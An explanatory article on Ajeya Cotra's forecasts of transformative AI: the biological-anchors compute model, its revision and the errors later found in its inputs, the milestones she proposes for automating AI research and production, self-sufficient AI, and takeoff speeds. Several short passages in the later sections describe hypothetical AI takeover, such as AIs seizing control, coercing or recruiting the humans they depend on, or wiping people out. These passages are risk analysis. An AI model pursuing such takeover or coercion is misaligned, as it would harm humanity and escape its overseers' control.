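# Ajeya Cotra's Planned Obsolescence essays on when transformative AI will arrive

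## The 2020 compute model and the 2022 revision

Ajeya Cotra forecasts when artificial intelligence will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began this work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose causes include reducing risks from AI. In 2023 she and the journalist Kelsey Piper started a blog, Planned Obsolescence. The blog moved to Substack in January 2026, and Cotra then joined METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In her essays on the blog, she predicts when AI will reach certain milestones and grades her earlier guesses. The essays build on *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a forecast of more than 200 pages that she drafted in 2020.

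Cotra told Daniel Filan, on his podcast AXRP, that she was trying to forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which she defined as software with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She took this to mean roughly tenfold faster economic growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her forecast was a "timeline", a probability distribution over the arrival date. The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not.

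Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive so it could plan its grants. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had written in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%. If that estimate held up, the foundation would spend more on AI risk and could aim its grants at existing companies and methods. Cotra (2020) presented her own view in *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to share its key graphics on social media, because the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's institutional position.

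### How much computation, by analogy with the brain

Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by asking in which year a developer could afford the computation to train one AI model that, copied and deployed everywhere, would transform the economy. The answer depends on how much computation training such a model would take with the methods of 2020, and how much a developer could buy in a given year. *grokking bioanchors*, a walk-through by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains both parts. Computation is measured here in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

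To estimate the requirement, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it had taken to "train". Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing does the work of one to ten operations. Cotra guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times as much computation per second. She reasoned that it could be somewhat less capable than a person, which would reduce the requirement by a factor of ten, but that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than what evolution produced, as with cameras and eyes.

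Knowing the size of a model does not tell you what it costs to train. Larger models need more data points, and Cotra estimated how many more from the scaling trends of existing networks. The awkward part is what counts as a data point. For a language model it is one word, after which the model finds out whether it predicted correctly. For a program that plays StarCraft it may be a ten-minute game, and for an animal under natural selection it is a life. Cotra named this the "effective horizon length", or training horizon: how much experience the model needs before it learns whether it did well. (METR later introduced a "time horizon", which measures the length of task an AI can complete. It is a different quantity.) Roughly, then:

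training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × training horizon in seconds × number of data points

Cotra considered training horizons from one second to a billion seconds and split that range into three anchors. Three other anchors drew on biology in different ways.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
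| Short horizon | Brain-scale model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 35% together with long horizon |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 35% together with short horizon |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

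The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra told Filan that the weights are judgement calls, and they drew most of the criticism she received. She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because machine-learning systems had always needed more experience than people do to learn a task. A human upbringing takes only about 10²⁴ FLOP, and if that were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already. She gave the genome anchor less weight because nobody was having much success with models of that kind. As a check, she weighted all the anchors equally. This hardly moved the median, but it did change the chance of arrival within five or ten years, which the foundation cared about most.

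### When a developer could pay for it

Cotra extrapolated three trends for the other half of the model. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same result with less computation, would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

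The model multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar and by the gain from better algorithms since 2020 to get the largest training run a developer could afford in a given year, in 2020-equivalent FLOP. The probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution at or below that number, so it rises as the affordable run grows and reaches the higher anchors.

The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also warned that the date when training becomes affordable is only a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. It might arrive later if developers lack suitable data or training environments by then, or earlier if several specialised systems can do the job together before any single model can.

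### The 2022 revision

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave a probability of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020, she had given 15% by 2036.

The change she ranked first was to the capabilities she thought transformative AI would need. In 2020 she had pictured a model able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it enough for AI to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that automate everything else. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI tools that made them ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. Her later essays on automating AI research start from this idea. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating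 all of them. One reader objected that AI research is often limited by computing power for experiments rather than by human labour, in which case automating the labour would help less.

The lower bar also led Cotra to expect a shorter training horizon. She had expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills quickly, as people do, and teaching a model to learn might require long practice episodes. She had seen no sign since 2020 that this was becoming possible with little compute. But a model that mostly writes machine-learning code may not need that ability, since there is a great deal of code to train on. She therefore gave substantial weight to a language model scaled up to about brain size, a case that the 2020 report had given little prominence. A language model's horizon is around one second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds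 for her original short-horizon anchor.

She had other reasons, mostly smaller:

- Her 2020 figure for how much computation a dollar buys had been nearly ten times too low.
- Profitable AI products would draw more money into research on chips and algorithms, and early AI systems might do some of that research, so past trends would probably speed up.
- Deep learning had gone on improving with scale and had not hit a wall, a modest update since she had expected as much.
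- On some benchmarks AI had improved faster than forecasters predicted.

Two considerations favored later dates. Researchers found in 2022 that for the best use of computation, data should grow in proportion to a model's size, whereas Cotra had assumed it grows more slowly (as size to the power 0.8). A model of fixed, brain-like size would therefore need more data and more computation to train. The finding also lets developers reach a given level of performance with less computation, which is why some readers thought it should bring dates forward, but Cotra had fixed the model's size rather than its performance. She was also surprised that so few companies had turned language models into products of lasting value, which suggested either that the models were less impressive than they looked or that useful products were harder to build.

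Readers also found it odd that the new probability rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by one point a year after that. Cotra answered that spending on training was then growing from a low base and could not keep up that pace for decades, so if the boom did not produce transformative AI, the chance of it arriving in any given year would drop. That justifies a slowdown at some point, but it is harder to see why it should come right at 2040.

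### The inputs against what happened

Scott Alexander checked the model against six years of data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He took his comparison from John Crox's report card on a successor model, which the researcher Tom Davidson built in 2023 by adding a term for AI that speeds up AI research. Crox used actual figures from Epoch AI for 2020 to 2025.

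Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close, which is impressive given how strange the present data-centre boom would have sounded in 2020. She left out one smaller factor, that training runs would get longer. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%, a tripling each year.

The difference between those growth rates compounds. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies the value of each FLOP by 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

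According to Alexander, Cotra's combined inputs implied that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's range is about twelve orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap would take almost 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual one. Correcting only the algorithmic figure shortens the time to 13 years, so that figure accounts for nearly all of the difference. (This calculation holds the rates constant, whereas Cotra slowed spending growth after 2025 and put ceilings on all three trends.) Crox's recalculation, which used Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's model, moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

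Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, the part of the model on which she said she had spent the least time. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra used a slower rate because she suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI. The paper's unadjusted rate would have given her efficiency gains of about 68% a year, or a factor of roughly 180 over a decade. Her adjustment made the estimate less accurate, but most of the error came from the source. Matching an old image classifier is an easy target, and later research found much faster gains on hard ones.

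At least two people had pointed out weaknesses in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked, almost in passing, that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and objected that she had entered the rate as a single fixed value rather than a distribution.

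### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 200% is itself an estimate, and more recent work points higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and related it to training computation:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Llama models. Meta had trained each family with a single recipe at several sizes, so only computation differed within a family. The average k was 0.168. They then found that b was rising by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving in computation is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Over ten years that would be a factor of 60 million.

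That number is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The three families give factors of about 5, 4 and 20 a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the value of 20 but had no firm reason to drop it. Even so, Cotra's 1.3 is near the bottom of the range.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, one technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 times at 10²⁵. If much of algorithmic progress works like this, it has no single rate, and measuring it on a small, old task will give too low a figure. Cotra's 2020 model doesn't account for this, because it multiplies algorithms and computation together as if they were independent.

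Evidence from inside Anthropic points the same way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released data on how well the company's successive models predict text, and judged that recent growth in capabilities came mainly from algorithmic progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, as the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

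A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is below the median of all of Cotra's anchors, but those anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so the comparison has to account for algorithmic progress since then. At her rate of progress, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2020, which is still short of the lifetime anchor. If algorithms instead become six times as efficient each year, it is equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰, which is within a factor of about 20 of the short-horizon anchor. The assumed rate of progress almost entirely determines whether today's models look decades away from her thresholds or close to the first big one.

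### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought Cotra's whole approach was a mistake. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computer programs use computation differently, so you can infer very little about how much a program needs from how much a brain uses. He thought the amount an AI needs depends on the method used to build it, which nobody will know until the AI is nearly finished. Separately, based on his own views about AI, he thought Cotra's dates were too late, because people would keep looking for better methods and would probably find one before the brute-force route became affordable.

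Cotra replied to the Moravec comparison that the older forecasts had counted only the hardware needed to run a brain-sized program, while she had also counted the computation needed to search for that program. Defenders of the report also said that the year when training one giant model with 2020 methods becomes affordable was meant as a soft upper limit, not a precise date, because such training is a crude way to reach transformative AI. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence, arguing that if better methods predictably arrive first, the estimate is predictably late and a distribution centred on 2050 is wrong.

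A related complaint is that the model's output merely reflects the user's assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, entered his own preferred values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median around 2030. If the same method can yield 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the values, perhaps people choose values that fit the date they already expect. Kokotajlo replied that, in his case, working through the model had changed his mind.

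Alexander finds both Cotra and Yudkowsky partly right. By early 2026 he saw no new paradigm of the kind he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. Progress had mostly followed smooth, measurable trends in computation, as Cotra had bet. The closest thing to a break was the arrival around 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer, and he thought it too small to upset a model that spans so many orders of magnitude. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that timelines would be shorter than Cotra's, either because deep learning paid off early or because something replaced it, and the first seems to be happening. The odd collection of anchors turned out to matter little. The extremes roughly cancel, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

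The error was therefore mostly in one parameter. The model's structure was also partly at fault, because it gave that parameter a single fixed value and kept it separate from the scale of computation. As a result, the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now treat as their median. Six years of data have tested only the half of the model that estimates how much computation developers can afford. Nobody has yet trained a model that is transformative in Cotra's sense, so her estimate of the computation required, which Yudkowsky attacked, remains untested.

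## From larger models to AI that does AI research

In 2020 Cotra had treated transformative AI as something a developer would produce with one enormous training run. On Planned Obsolescence she paid more attention to what people do with a model after training it. In *Scale, schlep, and systems*, from October 2023, she and Piper attributed the rapid progress of language models to "scale" and "schlep." Scale means training larger models on more data with more computation, and using that computation more efficiently. Schlep is the tedious work of making a model useful, such as writing better prompts, retraining it on a few well-chosen examples, connecting it to web search, or building a product around it.

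Scale had contributed far more than schlep up to then. GPT-2 failed college-level multiple-choice tests on which GPT-4 earned a B+. But Cotra and Piper thought schlep alone would probably bring major economic change within a decade, even if nobody ever trained a model larger than GPT-4. Their main example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Without it, a model has to commit to each word as it goes. Larger models gain more from the technique, so scale and schlep reinforce each other. Cotra and Piper also imagined a model that could work on one question for days, writing notes to itself. The coding agents of 2026 work much like this, but those of 2023 did not. Auto-GPT, the best known of them, kept doing more research instead of starting on the task.

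More useful systems need not mean faster economic growth. The Planned Obsolescence essay *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, also from 2023, accepts economists' usual view that a new technology raises output once and growth then returns to its normal rate. Computers and the internet did not speed growth up. Over the very long run, though, growth has sped up, from below 0.1% a year in the distant past to about 1% around 1800 and 3% in recent decades. The essay attributes this to people putting far more effort into innovation. About 20 million people now work in research and development, perhaps 1,000 times the effort of 2,000 years ago.

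AI could increase that effort again. By the author's rough estimate, the chips that trained a hypothetical GPT-8 could run 3 billion copies of it day and night, and the world's research effort would grow more than a hundredfold. In the essay's figures, a thousandfold increase in effort accompanied growth about 30 times faster. If the same relation held, a hundredfold increase would make growth about ten times faster, which matches Cotra's definition of transformative AI. This extrapolation is crude, and it assumes that AI can do the physical part of research as well as the thinking.

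Cotra expected the speed-up to begin in AI research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion," in which a machine that surpasses people at everything designs still better machines. In Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, from April 2023, Cotra called the popular version of this story too all-or-nothing. Researchers were already handing small tasks to language models, and one she knew had put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. She expected each generation of models to take over more of the work of building the next, so progress could speed up a lot before any model could do the whole job.

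### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A gradual process like this has no obvious arrival date. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) argued that the definition of "powerful AI" matters more the sooner you expect it. If you expect it within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple your median timeline.

Cotra's own definition of "full automation of AI R&D", from January 2026, shows the problem. Under it, AI R&D is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. She gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026. She admitted that the 25% was arbitrary, and in April she set out the whole scale it lies on.

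For any sector of the economy, let H be the share of output lost if all the humans in it stopped working, and A the share lost if all the AIs or other machines disappeared.

| Threshold | Condition | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | H is below 100% | The machines can make some progress, however slow, without people |
| Parity | A is greater than H | Losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the humans |
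| Full automation, as defined in January | H is below 25% | The AIs alone would keep up more than three quarters of the pace |
| Supremacy | H is below zero | Output would rise if the humans left |

H and A need not sum to 100%. Yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants, and by 100% if the farmers stopped working, because tractors can't run a farm by themselves. People and machines are complements here, so farm machinery is very valuable but still not adequate. In chess, by contrast, computers have reached supremacy, because anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave humans out entirely.

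A simpler reading of parity is that the AIs working alone would achieve more than the humans working alone. AIs could reach that point while still being bad at working alone. If farmers without machines could produce only 5% of today's harvest, machines would reach parity once they could produce 6% without farmers. Cotra expects a less extreme case in AI research, but she still expects people to be better at many important subtasks when AI reaches parity.

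So you can't tell from a measured speed-up which threshold AI has passed. In the November essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from a METR report that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, the company would lose about half its progress without the AIs, which puts A near 50%. H could still be anything up to 100%. For parity, the AIs working alone would have to match the pace of people working without AI.

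Cotra places her 25% definition somewhat beyond parity. In a note to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that she expects the two at similar times and that her forecasts are too noisy to separate them. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a stricter cutoff of about 5%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he gave similar chances by the end of 2028 to AI research parity (30%) and his stricter version (26%). The exact cutoff seems to matter less than which sector you apply it to.

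### Six milestones and their dates

Cotra applied the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, and power plants.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AIs were probably just short of adequacy at AI research. If giant teams of AI agents replaced every human researcher, she expected the agents to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still push the frontier forward a little over years. Nobody is likely to know right away when AIs reach adequacy, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

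Her dates, as of April 2026, were roughly these:

| Milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | By about 2028 | She expected it "in the next couple years" and would not have been shocked if it had already happened |
| AI research parity | Early 2030 | Her median, as Greenblatt quotes it |
| AI research supremacy | By about early 2031 | She expected it within a year of research parity |
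| AI production adequacy | Before mid-2032 | Inferred, since it has to come before production parity |
| AI production parity | Mid-2032 | Her median, as Greenblatt quotes it |
| AI production supremacy | After mid-2032 | Inferred from the order of the thresholds |

These dates bear out her point about definitions. Counting from April 2026, research adequacy was about two years away and production parity about six.

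Cotra expects the step from research parity to supremacy to be short because so many AIs would be doing research. At parity, millions of AI researchers would in effect be working on AI, compared with thousands of people today, and she estimated in Planned Obsolescence that this would "massively accelerate" progress. The objection that one reader raised in 2022 applies here too, since millions of AI researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. But if she is right, the resulting AIs would learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them.

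By the last milestone, people would only make things worse if they helped with any physical task that has a checkable result, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

The median wait between research parity and production parity is shorter than the two and a half years between their forecast dates. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warns that subtracting one median from another overstates the wait, because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up and push the later medians further out. In his own forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035.

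The dates Cotra gave in April may already be too late. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that by August, AI was reaching the kinds of tasks she had picked for 2026 about 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In November, she said that METR's report, taken naively, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

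### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra had already proposed a milestone close to production adequacy because she was tired of arguing about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some commentators thought Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, had more or less met that definition. Cotra disagreed, pointing out that it could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

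She had seen how loosely people use the term. She told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, about a conference panel of about ten people. Seven or eight agreed that AI able to do everything humans can do would probably exist by 2030, but eight also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she asked about the apparent contradiction, the panellists retreated to a much milder idea of AGI.

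Her replacement, in the Planned Obsolescence essay *Self-sufficient AI*, is a population of AI systems that, together with the physical infrastructure they run on, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would have to repair power lines and buildings to keep running. To grow, they could at first run more copies on existing chips by making their code more efficient. After that, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. Eventually they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive events such as geomagnetic storms, which would require new science.

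To meet this definition, AIs must actually do the necessary work, as well as be capable of it. If AI could run power plants but people still did the maintenance, the AIs might not survive a plague that killed everyone. Cotra sees this requirement as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, at most a couple of years after AI is capable enough. Anyone who expects slower automation disagrees with her about the future, not just about terms. The milestone also matters for extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon shut down too. They might still seize control before then, while relying on people for some physical work.

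Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. She starts from "top-human-expert-dominating AI", Greenblatt's term for a system that beats the best human experts at everything they can do from a computer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she expected such systems in the early 2030s. They could direct people to build robots for them, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could run the factories that make more chips. She said robotics was speeding up for the same reasons as language models, namely larger models and more data.

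### Timothy B. Lee's objections

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks this is far too fast. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in Asterisk magazine, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main objection is that machines in the physical world take longer to become widespread than anyone expects. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week will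 not pay for itself. Even after someone builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. She pointed out that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and asked whether one should extrapolate if production doubled annually. Lee agreed that manufacturing follows predictable curves once it gets going, but said reliability does not. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

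Starting from 10,000 robots a year, annual doubling would produce about 10 million robots in ten years and 100 million in a little over 13. So even if every robot worked perfectly and none wore out, Cotra's ten-year timeline would require faster growth, a world that can run on about 10 million robots, or some other route. She mentioned one in which very intelligent AIs direct laboratory work and invent tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee did not rule this out, but thought it might take decades.

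Lee also doubts that AIs would have enough knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because particular workers in Taiwan hold so much of the know-how. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on those workers' tasks because doing so is profitable, and that future AIs may be good enough at learning by trial and error to work out the rest. Her forecast doesn't require AIs to start from textbooks alone, because it assumes that AIs and people will work side by side for years, but it does require someone to bother automating every step in the supply chain.

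Lee questioned whether they would bother. Automating a chip factory would save some salaries, but he was not sure the factory would run any faster. It is often cheapest to have a specialised machine do 95% to 99% of a job and a person do the rest, and a company that does this has little reason to remove the person. Cotra replied that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected, and that automation would help it build more factories. This is a good reason to automate whatever limits chip production, but a weaker reason to automate a remote mine, and there she relies on general-purpose robots becoming good enough to handle odd jobs of every kind.

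The two are closer on a weaker milestone. Lee accepted that AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thought this would take tens of millions of people, spread across all the places where mines need working or cables need fixing. Cotra guessed that today's AI also depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track that number. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI would need to coerce or recruit only that small group to do without everyone else. Lee will watch the number, cost and durability of humanoid robots, and a rapid rise in their number would change his mind even if their hands were poor.

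### Takeoff speed

Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he expects self-sufficiency to take about 50 years. Cotra believes that gaps like this explain most of the disagreement about the dangers of AI. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she argued that many people who are not worried expect AGI very early but expect AI to change the physical world very late.

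"Takeoff speed" traditionally means the time from AGI to superintelligence. Since both terms are vague, Cotra proposed measuring progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She would then estimate how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields.

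- **Fast takeoff:** Centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman through better software alone, while physical technology hardly changes. Then it invents things like molecular nanotechnology almost at once.
- **Slow takeoff:** The world becomes unrecognisable within several years. AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the loop has to include factories and robots, so people would see physical changes before AI had fully automated science.
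- **No takeoff:** About one year of progress per year, or modestly more. AI may even be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

A "slow" takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. People disagree about whether to expect one or no takeoff at all largely because they extrapolate from different stretches of history. On 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that sceptics look at the past 150 years, when electricity, television and computers all arrived and growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year. People who expect an explosion look at the past 10,000 years, over which growth sped up many times. Sceptics can also dismiss predictions of a revolution because they have heard them before, while their opponents can answer that the bottlenecks people cite might rule out growth of 1,000% a year but don't show that it must stay at 2%.

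Cotra's measure makes several arguments about risk easier to follow. If a six-month lead in AI gave a country a lead of centuries in weapons, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else. Without a takeoff, the same lead in AI would put it only about six months ahead in weapons. AIs would be able to wipe people out if they could quickly invent both a deadly plague and the machines they needed to survive, but not if they depended on human repair crews.

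She bases her stronger claim, that takeoff speed accounts for most of the disagreement about risk, on conversations with people on both sides, and offers no survey to support it. She has noticed a strong correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and worrying about risk, though somebody could expect a fast takeoff and still think AI will be easy to control, or expect a slow one and worry about what governments will do with it. The correlation helps explain the policy debate. In her account, people who want to speed AI up expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35. People who want to slow it down expect the upheaval to take between a week and five years and would like to stretch it to ten.

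## Her year-ahead predictions and how they scored

Most of Cotra's milestones are still years off, so nobody can score her dates for them yet. She also makes predictions that can be checked within a year. Her case for doing so goes back to *Language models surprised us*, an essay she drafted with Piper in August 2023. In 2021, a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had estimated how language models would score on two hard tests by June 2022. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the best model got 68%. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, they expected about 13% and the best model got 50%.

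Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. In 2022 he made forecasts for the following year, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, close to the middle. Cotra and Piper urged other researchers to register forecasts too, about what AI would do in the real world as well as on benchmarks. Cotra expected more surprises. Experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million, while she thought one would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

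### The 2025 survey

In December 2024 Cotra answered eleven questions about the coming year in a survey from the forecasting group Sage. A year later, in *AI predictions for 2026*, she reported that her forecasts had been far too low on revenue and somewhat too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered the survey.

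The revenue question covered the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December revenue times twelve). Cotra predicted a rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and Sage reported $30.5 billion. She suspected that the starting figure was too low, since a friend had put it at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the same corrected figure and traces the error to an OpenAI number from August 2024. Cotra's prediction was 3.8 times her baseline. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $24 billion, so the baseline error accounts for roughly half of her miss.

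Cotra still came third out of 421 forecasters. Her miss on revenue barely affected her rank because nearly everyone else missed too (the median forecast was $16 billion). Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI.

### What she predicted for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra gave medians for five quantities, and a range for all but one.

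| Quantity | Starting value | Median for end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | Cotra has judged it too low since March |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | None given | 174, so too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | Probably too low; December revenue not yet known |
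| Americans who name technology as the top issue | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% | Depends on Gallup's December poll |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points | Needs a similar poll near the end of the year |

At the time, the Epoch Capabilities Index combined 37 benchmarks into one score in arbitrary units. A model's score implies roughly how well it should do on each benchmark, so one forecast could replace many. The best score was rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra's median forecast of 169 continued that trend. She calculated that this score corresponded to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but guessed 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a test.

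GPT-6 Astra matched her forecast of 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, as Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported. That is a gain of 20 points, compared with the 15 she expected. She gave no range, so you can't tell how surprised she should be. A high index score also doesn't mean a model can work as well as an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

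According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion in revenue by July. Growth would have had to almost stop for the December total to stay under Cotra's median prediction of $110 billion. She mistakenly described that median as a roughly fivefold increase, matching her best guess for the previous year's growth, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

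She also gave small chances to four extreme outcomes by 31 December: 10% for full automation of AI R&D, 5% for AI that dominates top human experts, 2.5% for self-sufficient AI, and 0.5% for a loss of control that even the US military could not reverse. These forecasts are linked, because she thought the last three outcomes would most likely come about through AI research becoming automated around the middle of the year, followed by very rapid progress.

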